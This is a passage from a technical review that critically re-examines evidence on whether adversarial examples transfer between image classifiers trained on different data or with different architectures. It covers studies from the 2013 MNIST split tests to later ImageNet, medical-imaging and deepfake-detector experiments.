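The rate of 5.9% from narrow P1 to P2 corresponds to p = 15/256, which gives a 95% interval (z = 1.96) of about 3.6% to 9.4%. Noise of similar size gave the P2 network an error of 2.4%, below this interval. The adversarial examples therefore probably caused more errors than the noise did, but the difference could be anywhere from about one to seven percentage points. For the lowest rate, 5.1%, the interval is 3.0% to 8.5%, and its lower end is barely above the noise rate.

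Even this comparison assumes that the 256 images were typical of the test set. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced MNIST's images to their writers. High school students wrote the first 5,001 test digits, and employees of the US Census Bureau wrote the rest, which are much cleaner and cause few errors. If Szegedy and colleagues took the first 256 test images, all of them came from students. A network with 2.1% error on the whole test set could have up to about 4% error on the students' half, which is inside the intervals for both 5.1% and 5.9%. If they drew the images at random, this problem does not arise.

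Katzir and Elovici's results show why the choice of images matters. In their MNIST experiment, the average transfer rate had a standard deviation of two percentage points among adversarial examples made from the same image, but 18 points across all examples. Examples made from a few of the images fooled most of the target networks, while those made from most images rarely fooled any.

These doubts don't apply to the larger differences. Yadav and Bottou point out that two classifiers are easier to compare when researchers test them on the same images, because only the images on which they disagree matter. One classifier is worse, with 95% confidence, if the difference between the two error counts is at least about 1.7 times the square root of the number of images that only one of them gets wrong. Examples from narrow P1 fooled the wide P1 network on 67 images and the P2 network on 15, a difference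 of 52. Even if no image fooled both, a difference of about 15 would be enough. Examples from wide P1 fooled the narrow P1 network on 16 images and the P2 network on 13, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Sampling error is also far too small to explain the amplified rates. The lowest is 22%, for which a sample of 256 gives an interval of about 17% to 27%, and the corresponding noise rate is 2.7%. The evidence for transfer to a network trained on new images is therefore much stronger at a distortion of 0.1 than at minimum distortion.

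None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. Szegedy and colleagues trained each network once, and all four results across training sets involve the same network, P2. If P2 was unusually hard or easy to fool, or if its adversarial examples were unusually good or bad at fooling other networks, all four results are affected. Later tests with split training data used more networks. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) used 50, each trained on 10,000 random MNIST images.

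### What the two halves have in common

P1 and P2 share no images but come from the same collection. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, counts 539 people who wrote the MNIST training digits and 535 others who wrote the test digits. The creators of MNIST kept the two groups apart, so none of the three networks had seen the handwriting in the perturbed images.

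Szegedy and colleagues report no such separation of writers between the two training halves. Each training writer contributed about 111 digits on average, so a random split would put digits from practically every writer in both halves. A cut in the middle of the set would put most of the Census employees in only one half but leave the 250 high school students, who wrote nearly half of the images, in both. Yadav and Bottou found that the employees' digits are in their original sequence, one writer after another, while the students' digits are in random order and alternate with the employees' digits through almost the whole training set.

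The halves also went through the same image processing. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error in it had left the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set, so the offset affects what a network learns. A second defect left faint, regular patterns in the dark parts of thick strokes. Both halves contain these flaws, so a perturbation that exploited either one could fool networks trained on P1 as well as networks trained on P2.

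P2 is a new sample from the same distribution, the underlying population of images from which both halves come. The experiment can therefore rule out that all the transfer comes from coincidences in a particular sample of 30,000 images, but not that it comes from coincidences found throughout MNIST. Ruling those out would require a target trained on digits that other people had collected and processed separately.

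The test is also limited to three small networks that sort simple greyscale images into ten classes. Szegedy and colleagues did not report a split-data test on photographs or with convolutional networks.

### The claim and the figures

Szegedy and colleagues described the result more cautiously after presenting the error rates than in their list of the properties of adversarial examples. In the list, they wrote that "a relatively large fraction" of the examples fool networks trained from scratch on a disjoint training set, and they used the same phrase for networks with different hyperparameters. After presenting the error rates, they concluded that the examples remain hard for a network trained on other images, but that "their effectiveness decreases considerably".

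The second description fits the figures better. At minimum distortion, 5.9% and 8.2% are not a large fraction, especially as about two points of each are errors the target makes on clean images. "Large fraction" is reasonable for the amplified rates of 43% and 27%, but the list of properties omits that the perturbations had to be enlarged. Using one phrase for both kinds of generalisation also obscures the largest contrast in the experiment. At a distortion of 0.1, nearly every example still caused an error when the layer widths changed, but fewer than half did when the training data changed.

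Later papers often repeated the stronger version. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the 2013 paper, wrote that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, misclassify the same example "in many cases". Katzir and Elovici's introduction extends the finding to models that use different algorithms and learn from "independent datasets", although most readers would not consider two halves of MNIST independent. *Meet You Halfway* (2022) goes further, citing the 2013 paper for the claim that the same example would fool a network with another architecture and a disjoint dataset "with high probability". When both architecture and training set changed, Szegedy and colleagues had measured error rates of 5.1% and 8.2% at minimum distortion, and 22% and 50% after amplification.

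## Later experiments that change the model and keep the data

The 2013 cross-model test included no convolutional networks and no pair of models that differed only in initial weights, and it counted any wrong answer from the target model as a success. Later researchers addressed these limitations while keeping the training data the same. They found that adversarial examples also transfer between large classifiers trained on photographs, and from one learning method to another, but mostly when the perturbation is much larger than the minimum needed to fool the source model. A fooled target often gives the same wrong answer as the source, but rarely one that an attacker chose in advance.

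### Repairing adversarial digits

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, ran the L-BFGS attack on four MNIST networks, one of them convolutional. They used one value of the constant c for each network instead of searching for the best value for each image, and the average distortions ranged from 0.084 to 0.098. The convolutional network had the lowest error on clean test digits, at 0.9%, but its error on the adversarial examples made to attack it was 100%.

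Gu and Rigazio then trained denoisers, networks meant to turn an adversarial digit back into the original. They trained each denoiser on one classifier's adversarial examples and used it to repair those of all four classifiers. They tested each repaired digit on the classifier that its adversarial version was designed to fool. The table gives that classifier's error after the repair. Before the repair, the error was close to 100%. The last column is for a denoiser trained only on random noise.

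| Classifier attacked | Denoiser trained on its own examples | On other non-convolutional networks' examples | On the convolutional network's examples | On random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 2.3–2.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 2.2–2.3% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.7% | 3.5–3.6% | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 7.6–8.3% | – | 9.1% |

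Every denoiser removed more than 90% of the errors, and Gu and Rigazio concluded that the adversarial examples of different networks are quite similar. But the experiment doesn't measure transfer, because they never tested one network's examples on another without denoising them first. A denoiser can remove two perturbations because both are faint speckle that doesn't belong in a digit, even if they have unrelated effects on two classifiers.

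The results for denoisers trained on noise weaken even the conclusion about similarity. For each non-convolutional network, a denoiser trained on another such network's adversarial examples did almost as well as one trained on the network's own, and far better than one trained on noise. When one of the two networks was convolutional, training on the other's examples was little better than training on noise, and in two cases slightly worse. The non-convolutional networks' perturbations therefore seem to share a specific structure, but there is little sign that the convolutional network's perturbations share it.

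### Other learning methods

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did measure transfer, and between models that have much less in common. They trained five classifiers on the same 50,000 MNIST digits:

- a convolutional neural network
- logistic regression, a linear classifier like the softmax models of 2013
- a support vector machine, which places its boundaries to leave the widest possible gap between classes
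- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training images.

A sixth model took a vote among the five.

The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The tree's output changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but the tree was still vulnerable to examples computed on a model that has one. The voting ensemble did better but still misclassified 44.14% of the same examples.

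The neural network was the hardest to fool. Its error ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source, compared with 47.20% to 89.29% for the decision tree. These ranges appear to include each model's error on its own adversarial examples, so the highest transfer rates may be lower. The error rates also count any digits the target would have misclassified without an attack.

Papernot and colleagues used large perturbations by the standards of the 2013 paper. For most source models, their attack changed each pixel by up to 0.25, and the average change was 11.5% of the brightness range. If every pixel changed by either 0.25 or nothing, about 46% of them changed, which gives a distortion of roughly 0.17. The largest average in the 2013 cross-model table was 0.14. The attack on the decision tree made an average change of only 1.05%, so its examples may have transferred poorly just because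 their perturbations were so much smaller.

The experiment extends the 2013 claim from different hyperparameters to different learning methods, at least for large perturbations of simple digits. (A separate experiment in the same paper also split the training data.)

### Photographs and the size of the perturbation

Liu and colleagues studied the same question on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They tested ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, along with VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 test images that all five networks classified correctly without a perturbation. The table gives the success rates against networks that the attacker had not used. In the targeted rows, success means that the network assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class.

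| Attack | Average distortion | Success on another network |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one source, small steps | 0.005–0.006 | 0–16% |
| Untargeted, one source, large steps | about 0.09 | 61–95% |
| Untargeted, four sources at once | about 0.07 | 94–100% |
| Targeted, one source | about 0.09 | 0–4% |
| Targeted, four sources at once | about 0.12 | 11–46% |

The first two rows use the same attack with different step sizes. Both versions fooled the source network on every image, but the average success rate on the other networks was about 8% for the small perturbations and 80% for the large ones. Random noise of about the same size as the large perturbations caused errors on 14% to 33% of images, depending on the network. Most of the 80% therefore comes from the perturbations' structure, but noise alone would have produced a noticeable part.

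The small perturbations in Liu and colleagues' experiments are close in size to those in the 2013 ostrich pictures, which have no reported transfer rate. The results suggest that most of the ostrich pictures would not have fooled a second network, although the two studies used different networks and attacks.

Enlarging a perturbation does not make it more effective on every image. Liu and colleagues shifted one photograph by increasing amounts along a direction computed on VGG-16 and classified each version with ResNet-152. The predicted label went from right to wrong, back to right, and then changed again before staying wrong.

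The attack that works best on the source network does not always transfer best. A quick attack that computes the gradient only once failed on 1% to 5% of images on the source, where the slower attack in the table never failed. On the other networks, the quick attack did slightly better, averaging about 82% against 80%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports a similar pattern for Inception networks, another design for ImageNet. The source network's error was 63% to 69% under a single-step attack and more than 99% under a multi-step one, but multi-step attacks generally transferred somewhat less well. Taking many small steps may fit the perturbation too closely to one network.

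### Families of networks

Liu and colleagues tested three ResNets and saw no sign that adversarial examples transfer best between networks of similar design. Examples made on VGG-16 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 17%, while those made on the two other ResNets reduced it to 18% and 21%. With only 100 images, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made a much larger comparison in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, testing 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, which gave 306 pairs of source and target. With a multi-step untargeted attack, close to 100% of adversarial examples transferred between networks of different depths within each of the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. Transfer from most networks to other families was much weaker. Su and colleagues suggested that an attacker could identify the design of a hidden network by checking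 which family's adversarial examples fool it.

VGG was the exception, because examples made on its two networks transferred well to nearly all the other models. Su and colleagues think this may be because VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, a structure that the later designs build on. Transfer in the other direction was often weaker. For instance, examples from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG. The 2013 table had a similar asymmetry, but its perturbations also differed in size between sources. Su and colleagues used the same size limit for every source, so size is a less likely explanation for their result.

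Several features of the design make the exact rates hard to interpret. The near-100% results come from attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is almost five times the limit of 16/255 common in later work. Transfer was weaker at limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Su and colleagues left out images that the source network misclassified, but apparently not those that only the target misclassified. The weakest of the 18 networks classifies only 41.5% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, so it would look vulnerable to attacks from any source. But the rates also include attacks that failed on the source, which lowers them.

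The networks also take images of different sizes. Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial example can make it much less effective, so they cropped it or added a white border instead. If cropping or padding also weakens the example, this would affect only pairs of networks with different input sizes, and could explain some of the gap between families.

These problems don't explain why Liu and colleagues found no family effect. The two teams used different attacks and different versions of ResNet, and either difference could matter. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still listed inconsistent transfer across architectures as an open challenge.

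### Whether both models make the same mistake

Two models can both misclassify an image without agreeing on what it is. Let f be the source, g the target, y the correct class and x + r the adversarial example. The claim that adversarial examples generalise across models can then mean two things:

- **Weaker claim:** the target is wrong, so g(x + r) ≠ y.
- **Stronger claim:** the target is wrong in the same way as the source, so g(x + r) = f(x + r) ≠ y.

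All the transfer rates in Szegedy et al. (2013) measure how often a second model misclassifies an adversarial example, whether or not it gives the same wrong class as the source model. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class needs both models to give that class.

Liu and colleagues used untargeted examples made on VGG-16 to test the stronger claim, that different networks give an adversarial example the same wrong label. When VGG-16 and another network both misclassified an image, their labels matched in 17% to 23% of cases. They would match about 0.1% of the time if each network picked one of the 999 wrong classes at random, but a network that misidentifies a dog is likely to name a similar breed. Two networks would therefore sometimes agree even if the perturbation did not push them towards the same class.

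Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) devoted a study to this distinction, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They used three datasets of small images, each with ten classes, and selected 2,000 test images per dataset that every model classified correctly. They kept only the adversarial examples that fooled the source model, then recorded whether the target model classified each one correctly, made the same mistake as the source or made a different mistake.

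They also filled a gap in the 2013 test by training three networks of each architecture on the same data, two from the same initial weights and a third from different ones. Their targets included earlier versions of the source network, saved during its training.

Most of the fooled targets made the same mistake as the source. Across targets, the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate. Both rates were higher within an architecture family and for earlier versions of the source. The pattern also held when the attack aimed at a randomly chosen class, so a shared tendency to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, doesn't fully explain it. That check is imperfect because Waseda and colleagues compared the target's answer with the source's actual mistake, which was not always the chosen class.

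However similar the models were, they still made different mistakes on some adversarial examples. In one test, two networks had the same architecture, initial weights and training data, and differed only in random details of training such as the order of the images. About 20% of the examples from a single-step targeted attack still led the second network to a different wrong answer from the first. Larger perturbations led models to make the same mistake more often but did not reduce the share of different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues suggest that networks detect many of the same patterns in an adversarial example but give them different weight.

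The supplement to the published version, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), adds a test with 100 types of aircraft. When examples from a targeted attack on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16, the two networks made the same mistake in only 6% to 10% of cases, compared with the 1% expected from random errors. The networks made the same mistake much more often under untargeted attacks, and when they disagreed, they often predicted two aircraft from the same manufacturer.

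The supplement also has a result that bears directly on the 2013 method. Two attacks that look for the smallest sufficient perturbation produced examples that hardly transferred. In a training run of 100 epochs (passes through the training images), these examples did not even fool the source network as it had been 20 epochs earlier. A slightly less trained copy of the same network can therefore be different enough to resist examples made with minimum distortion.

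Individual cases can be hard to predict even when average transfer rates are high. Katzir and Elovici used a single source model to make 100 different adversarial examples from each of 100 photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. Different perturbations of the same photograph fooled different sets of target networks. So an attacker who knows that an image is easy to turn into a transferable example still can't be sure which targets a particular version will fool.

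### Making a chosen mistake transfer

Liu and colleagues' targeted examples always produced the chosen class on the network used to make them, but at most 4% did so on another network. Increasing the distortion from about 0.09 to 0.12 did not help. Liu and colleagues had picked target classes very different in meaning from the correct one, so that the attack could not benefit from classes that are easy to confuse.

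Attacking four networks at once did help. Liu and colleagues searched for a perturbation that raised the average probability the four gave to the chosen class, then tested it on the fifth. The success rate rose to between 38% and 46% when the fifth network was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNets had an advantage because two of the four networks used to attack them were also ResNets. Targeted attacks can therefore transfer, but they needed several source networks and a larger perturbation than untargeted attacks did.

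*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples transferred better to ordinary networks when they were made on robust networks, which are harder to fool with small perturbations, than when they were made on other ordinary networks. The improvement was most striking for targeted examples, which were largely ineffective when made on ordinary networks.

### Adversarially trained sources

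Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network robust. In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested how it affects the transfer of adversarial examples between models. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of 36 modern architectures. Some were convolutional networks and others were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

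Testing every pair would have taken too much computing time, so they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets. The attack was untargeted and could change each pixel by up to 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, so a lower number means more transfer.

| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
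|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained sources were better against both kinds of target, by about 35 percentage points against adversarially trained targets but only six against ordinary ones. The larger gap is partly due to how well adversarially trained targets resist ordinary sources. The convolutional networks among Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained models classify 57% to 69% of clean photographs correctly, so the 48% accuracy after attacks from ordinary sources is a fairly modest drop, while the 13% after attacks from adversarially trained sources is a much larger one.

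Awad and colleagues did not exclude photographs that a target already misclassified, so the table overstates how much damage each attack does. This does not affect the comparison between sources, because both rows use the same targets and photographs. A more serious uncertainty is that other differences in training could contribute to the result, because they downloaded the ordinary networks already trained but trained the robust ones themselves.

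The advantage of robust sources also held between convolutional networks and transformers, in both directions. The evidence for transformers is limited, however, because only one of the four source architectures and one of the eight target architectures were transformers. The 11.95% accuracy for transfer between adversarially trained transformers therefore comes from a single pair. Among ordinary networks, transfer was strong between small and large versions of the same design, including DenseNet, EfficientNet and the transformer. This fits the family effect that Su and colleagues found.

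For the 2013 claim, these results mean that a source model's training can matter as well as its architecture. The earlier finding that strongly regularised models make better sources supports this. Adversarial training partly changes the data too, since the network learns from altered copies of its training images, but it adds no new photographs.

### Classifiers with hand-designed features

All the neural networks above learn which patterns in an image to use. In January 2026, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* whether older systems, whose designers chose the patterns, are vulnerable to the same examples. The systems they tested used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which divide an image into small cells and record how strongly edges run in each direction. This discards much of the fine detail, so it might also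 discard an adversarial perturbation.

The adversarial examples came from VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. The HOG classifiers were trained only on CIFAR-10, so VGG-16's training data included all of their training images and many more. Hsain and colleagues tried eight versions of the HOG features, and accuracy fell with every one. With the best version and a limit of 4/255 on the change to each pixel, the accuracy of a support vector machine with curved boundaries fell from 86.2% to 59.8%. They concluded that hand-designed features offer no inherent protection.

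These accuracies are for images the classifiers had trained on, so the cause of much of the fall is unclear. The next table uses the single-step attack and one version of the features for which Hsain and colleagues also gave cross-validated accuracy, meaning accuracy on clean images held back from training.

| Classifier | Clean training images | Clean held-back images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
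|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundaries | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundaries | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

Three of the four classifiers did much better on their training images than on held-back ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, finds each training image itself among its stored examples. Any alteration could remove the advantage of memorisation, and with alterations of 4/255 the accuracy of these three fell only to about what it was on clean held-back images. Random noise might have had a similar effect, but Hsain and colleagues did not test it.

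The linear support vector machine gives clearer evidence, because it had memorised almost nothing and its accuracy still fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. At a perturbation size of 8/255, all four classifiers did far worse than on clean held-out images, so a loss of memorisation alone can't explain the result.

The single-step attack also did more damage than the multi-step one in all 32 combinations of these classifiers and feature settings. AlexNet showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 90% to about 77% under the single-step attack and 83% under the multi-step one. On VGG-16 itself, the multi-step attack did more damage, reducing accuracy to about 1%, compared with about 18% for the single-step attack.

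## Later experiments that change the training data

The 2013 split of MNIST changed the training data only slightly, because the second network learned from new images in the same collection. Training sets can differ much more than that:

| Difference between training sets | Example | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of one dataset | Two halves of MNIST | The image processing, the method of collection and often the people behind the images |
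| A separately collected dataset for the same task | Photographs from two editions of a recognition challenge | The classes and usually a similar way of choosing images |
| Another domain | Chest X-rays and everyday photographs | Very little, unless both models had the same pretraining |

Szegedy and colleagues tested only the smallest of these changes to the training data, which was to train networks on different samples of one dataset. Later experiments found that adversarial examples clearly transfer between such networks, and also between networks trained on separately collected datasets when the networks have the same architecture. The evidence for transfer between networks trained on different domains is much weaker.

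### An earlier test with PDF files

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) had already attacked classifiers by using a source model with separate training data. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, they studied programs that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones using counts of about 100 keywords in each file's internal structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might corrupt the file.

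Biggio and colleagues trained each target classifier on 500 files. In their limited-knowledge test, the attacker knew the keywords and the target's type, but not its weights or training files. The attacker trained a source classifier of the same type on 100 other files and used it to decide which keywords to add.

Biggio and colleagues ran the 100 files through the target and trained the source on the labels it assigned. This gave the attacker information about the target that Szegedy and colleagues did not use to train their source networks. It probably made little difference, because the target classified almost all these files correctly and training on the true labels gave similar results.

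An attacker with full knowledge of a linear support vector machine could get almost every malicious file past it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Attacks developed on a substitute model trained on other files were only slightly less successful. Neural networks with one hidden layer were harder to fool, even with full knowledge, because their gradients were often close to zero. Biggio and colleagues improved the attack on these networks by also making each file more similar to typical harmless files.

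Transfer may be easier here than with images. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every file, so the attack keeps adding one keyword, usually "/Linearized", until its count reaches a limit. The same keyword only has to be the strongest sign of a harmless file in both the source and the target classifier, and 100 files may be enough to learn which keyword that is. The attack was also designed to cause a confident mistake, while Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that caused any mistake.

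The same paper includes an attack on MNIST digits that makes a classifier label a 3 as a 7. The attack used full knowledge of the target classifier, so it does not test transfer.

### Who found the effect first

Members of both groups have written about which work came first. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email. They credit research on evasion, the security field's name for such attacks, with first showing transfer between learning algorithms, before the tests on deep networks.

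Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that Szegedy's and Biggio's groups discovered gradient-based attacks on neural networks concurrently. He accepts that Biggio's group published first, but his records include a 2012 email about Szegedy's work. He credits Szegedy's group with first observing transfer. Goodfellow also coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write that group's paper.

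Biggio and colleagues published evidence of transfer across training sets earlier in 2013, in a PDF experiment whose source and target classifiers had no training files in common. Their experiment is weaker evidence for transfer across learning algorithms, because the source and target were always the same type of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues extended the finding to image classification with ten classes, compared the perturbations with random noise, and tested transfer when the network's design changed as well as the training set.

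### Five samples of MNIST

Papernot and colleagues followed up the split-data test in their 2016 study of learning methods. They divided 50,000 MNIST training digits into five consecutive blocks of 10,000 and trained one model of each type on each block. They then made adversarial examples from the 10,000 test digits and tested them on models of the same type trained on the other blocks.

The blocks probably differed from each other more than random samples would, because of the order in which MNIST stores its digits. Consecutive blocks should contain digits from mostly different Census employees, although most of the students probably have digits in every block.

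Logistic regression was the most vulnerable method, with transfer rates above 94%. As with the softmax classifiers of 2013, the initial weights should make little difference, so the result should almost entirely reflect the change in training data. Goodfellow uses two logistic regression models, trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s, to illustrate why such models share adversarial examples. The two models learned similar weights, and a linear model's weights determine which pixels an attacker should change.

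Neural networks had transfer rates of at least 49%. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resistant to examples made on a model trained on another block of the data. Papernot and colleagues suggested that support vector machines resist these examples because they have wide margins between classes, and that the other two methods do so because they have no gradient.

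These rates include digits that the target would have misclassified anyway, and the perturbations were large. The attack on logistic regression and neural networks changed each pixel by up to 0.3, while the amplified perturbations of 2013 had a distortion of 0.1. Noise alone is still unlikely to explain the 94%, because linear classifiers in the 2013 cross-model test had error rates of only 11% to 23% under random noise with a distortion of 0.3.

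Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, divided the digits in the same way and tested a new attack on support vector machines. Transfer rates were 54% to 71% for machines with straight boundaries and 65% to 72% for machines with curved boundaries. They gave Papernot and colleagues' rate for support vector machines as around 40%.

The higher rates may come from the attack and how successes were counted. Han and Rubinstein altered each digit in 15 steps, continuing after the source had misclassified it, and counted a success if the target made a mistake within those steps. For the machines with curved boundaries, the target misclassified the digit before the source did in 7% to 11% of cases, when the digit was not yet an adversarial example for the source. The targets also misclassified some clean digits, about 5% when their boundaries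 were curved and 11% when they were straight, and the published rates do not clearly exclude these errors.

### Separating new images from new initial weights

The 2013 test did not compare networks that differed only in their initial weights. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) included this comparison in a study of three medical tasks: finding eye disease in retinal photographs, disease in chest X-rays, and cancer in images of lymph node tissue.

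They split each dataset into two equal halves, with no patient in both. This separated the data more strictly than the 2013 test did, where the same people probably wrote digits in both halves. They trained a target network on one half, then trained source networks of the same architecture on the same half, the other half, or half of the other half. All the networks started from different random weights.

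The next table gives the target's AUC, which is the probability that the target ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a lower AUC means a more effective attack. Each figure is an average over two attacks and two architectures, and the chest X-ray figures are also averaged over several conditions.

| Source's training images | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
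|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same half as the target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks were weaker when made with a model trained on different images, even after accounting for new initial weights. Attacks made with the other half of the training data still did about 70% as much damage as those made with the target's own half on retinal and chest images, and 43% as much on lymph node images. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. Shuffling the pixels of perturbations made with the target's own half left the AUC within about 0.01 of its clean value, so the damage came from the perturbations' structure.

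Halving the source network's training set weakened the attack greatly for retinal images and slightly for chest X-rays, but not for lymph node images. The weakening is hard to attribute to the difference in data alone, because a network trained on fewer images may also be less accurate.

Bortsova and colleagues also attacked target networks trained on only a tenth of one half of the data, using adversarial images made with source networks trained on all of the other half. When both networks started from random weights, the attacks had almost no effect. The lymph node target's AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. The retinal and chest results are less informative because those targets scored only 0.61 and 0.64 on clean images.

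Pretraining on ImageNet greatly increased transfer for retinal images. When the source and the small-data target were both pretrained, the target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13, although the two networks had no retinal images in common. The falls were smaller for chest X-rays, from 0.69 to 0.58, and for lymph nodes, from 0.79 to 0.73. Shared pretraining can therefore restore much of the transfer that is lost when networks are trained on separate task data. Part of the effect may come from the initial weights, which were identical for pretrained networks of the same architecture.

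### Two editions of an object-recognition challenge

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, tested changing the training data and changing the network separately. An object detector locates and names each object in a photograph. Detectors are scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

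Most of their tests across training sets used overlapping data, but a footnote reports one with no overlap. For that test, they trained two detectors based on ZFNet, a convolutional network, one on photographs from the 2007 edition of PascalVOC and the other on photographs from the 2012 edition. The two editions have different photographs but the same classes, so they are more alike than two datasets from unrelated groups would be.

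| Source | Target | What changed | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, 2012 | Training data | 56.03 | 25.40 |
| ZFNet, 2012 | ZFNet, 2007 | Training data | 58.70 | 30.41 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | VGG, 2007 | Network | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| VGG, 2007 | ZFNet, 2007 | Network | 58.70 | 56.41 |

The attack still lowered the score by about 30 points when the training data changed, but by only two or three when the network changed. The 2013 results with amplified perturbations showed the opposite pattern, with much more transfer after a change of layer widths than after a change of data. One likely reason is that ZFNet and VGG differ far more from each other than two small networks of the same depth do. Xie and colleagues' perturbations were also tiny, and Liu and colleagues had found that small perturbations rarely transfer between image classifiers with different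 designs.

Pretraining is another possible reason. Detectors of this kind normally start from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. If these detectors did, the two ZFNet detectors probably started with the same weights and the VGG detector with different ones. The comparison would then understate the effect of training two networks on entirely separate data.

A test across tasks fits this explanation. Perturbations made on a VGG network that labels every pixel of a photograph reduced the VGG detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33. Perturbations made on the ZFNet detector reduced it only to 66.63 on the same photographs, even though both detectors had the same task. Shared architecture could also explain this difference.

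Overlap between the training sets also appears to help perturbations transfer. Perturbations from a ZFNet trained on both 2007 and 2012 photographs cut the 2007 detector's score to 13.14, compared with 30.41 for those from a ZFNet trained only on 2012 photographs. But the combined set was also larger, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference. Randomly rearranging the perturbations removed nearly all their effect in the main tests.

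### Different kinds of deepfake

Mamede and colleagues (2026) trained four groups of deepfake detectors, each on a different kind of fake: face swaps, transferred facial expressions, edited faces and entirely synthetic faces. They trained a fifth group on all four. They found that the effect of sharing training data depended heavily on the attack.

Under AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, detectors trained on the same kind of fake had a transfer rate 3.19 percentage points higher than detectors trained on different kinds. This was a substantial relative increase, because AutoAttack's average transfer rate was only 7.21%. The 19.03-point difference mentioned earlier was measured with an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between detectors, but they did not measure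 the detectors' gradients to check.

Transfer could be weak even when training sets overlapped. The training set with all four kinds contained every edited face in the edited-only set. Under the second attack, the average transfer rate between detectors trained on these two sets was 13% to 14%, compared with 21% between detectors trained only on edited faces. These averages do not control for architecture or pretraining, and each detector was trained only once.

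An attacker may not know what kind of data the target model was trained on. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared source models trained on a normal data distribution with source models trained on a different one, using targets trained on various distributions. On average, the gradients of the sources trained on normal data aligned better with those of the targets, meaning that the directions that most raised the loss were more similar.

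### Perturbations learned from paintings and X-rays

Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, reported that an attack trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images could fool ImageNet classifiers with a success rate of up to 99%, while changing each pixel by at most 10/255. The headline results used a source classifier trained on ImageNet, as the targets were, so they don't show transfer between classifiers trained on different domains.

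The experiment used the paintings to train a generator, a network that takes an image and returns an altered version. A source classifier with fixed weights scores both the original and the altered version. Training adjusts the generator to lower the altered version's score for the original class relative to the other classes. The trained generator can alter new images without computing a gradient for each one.

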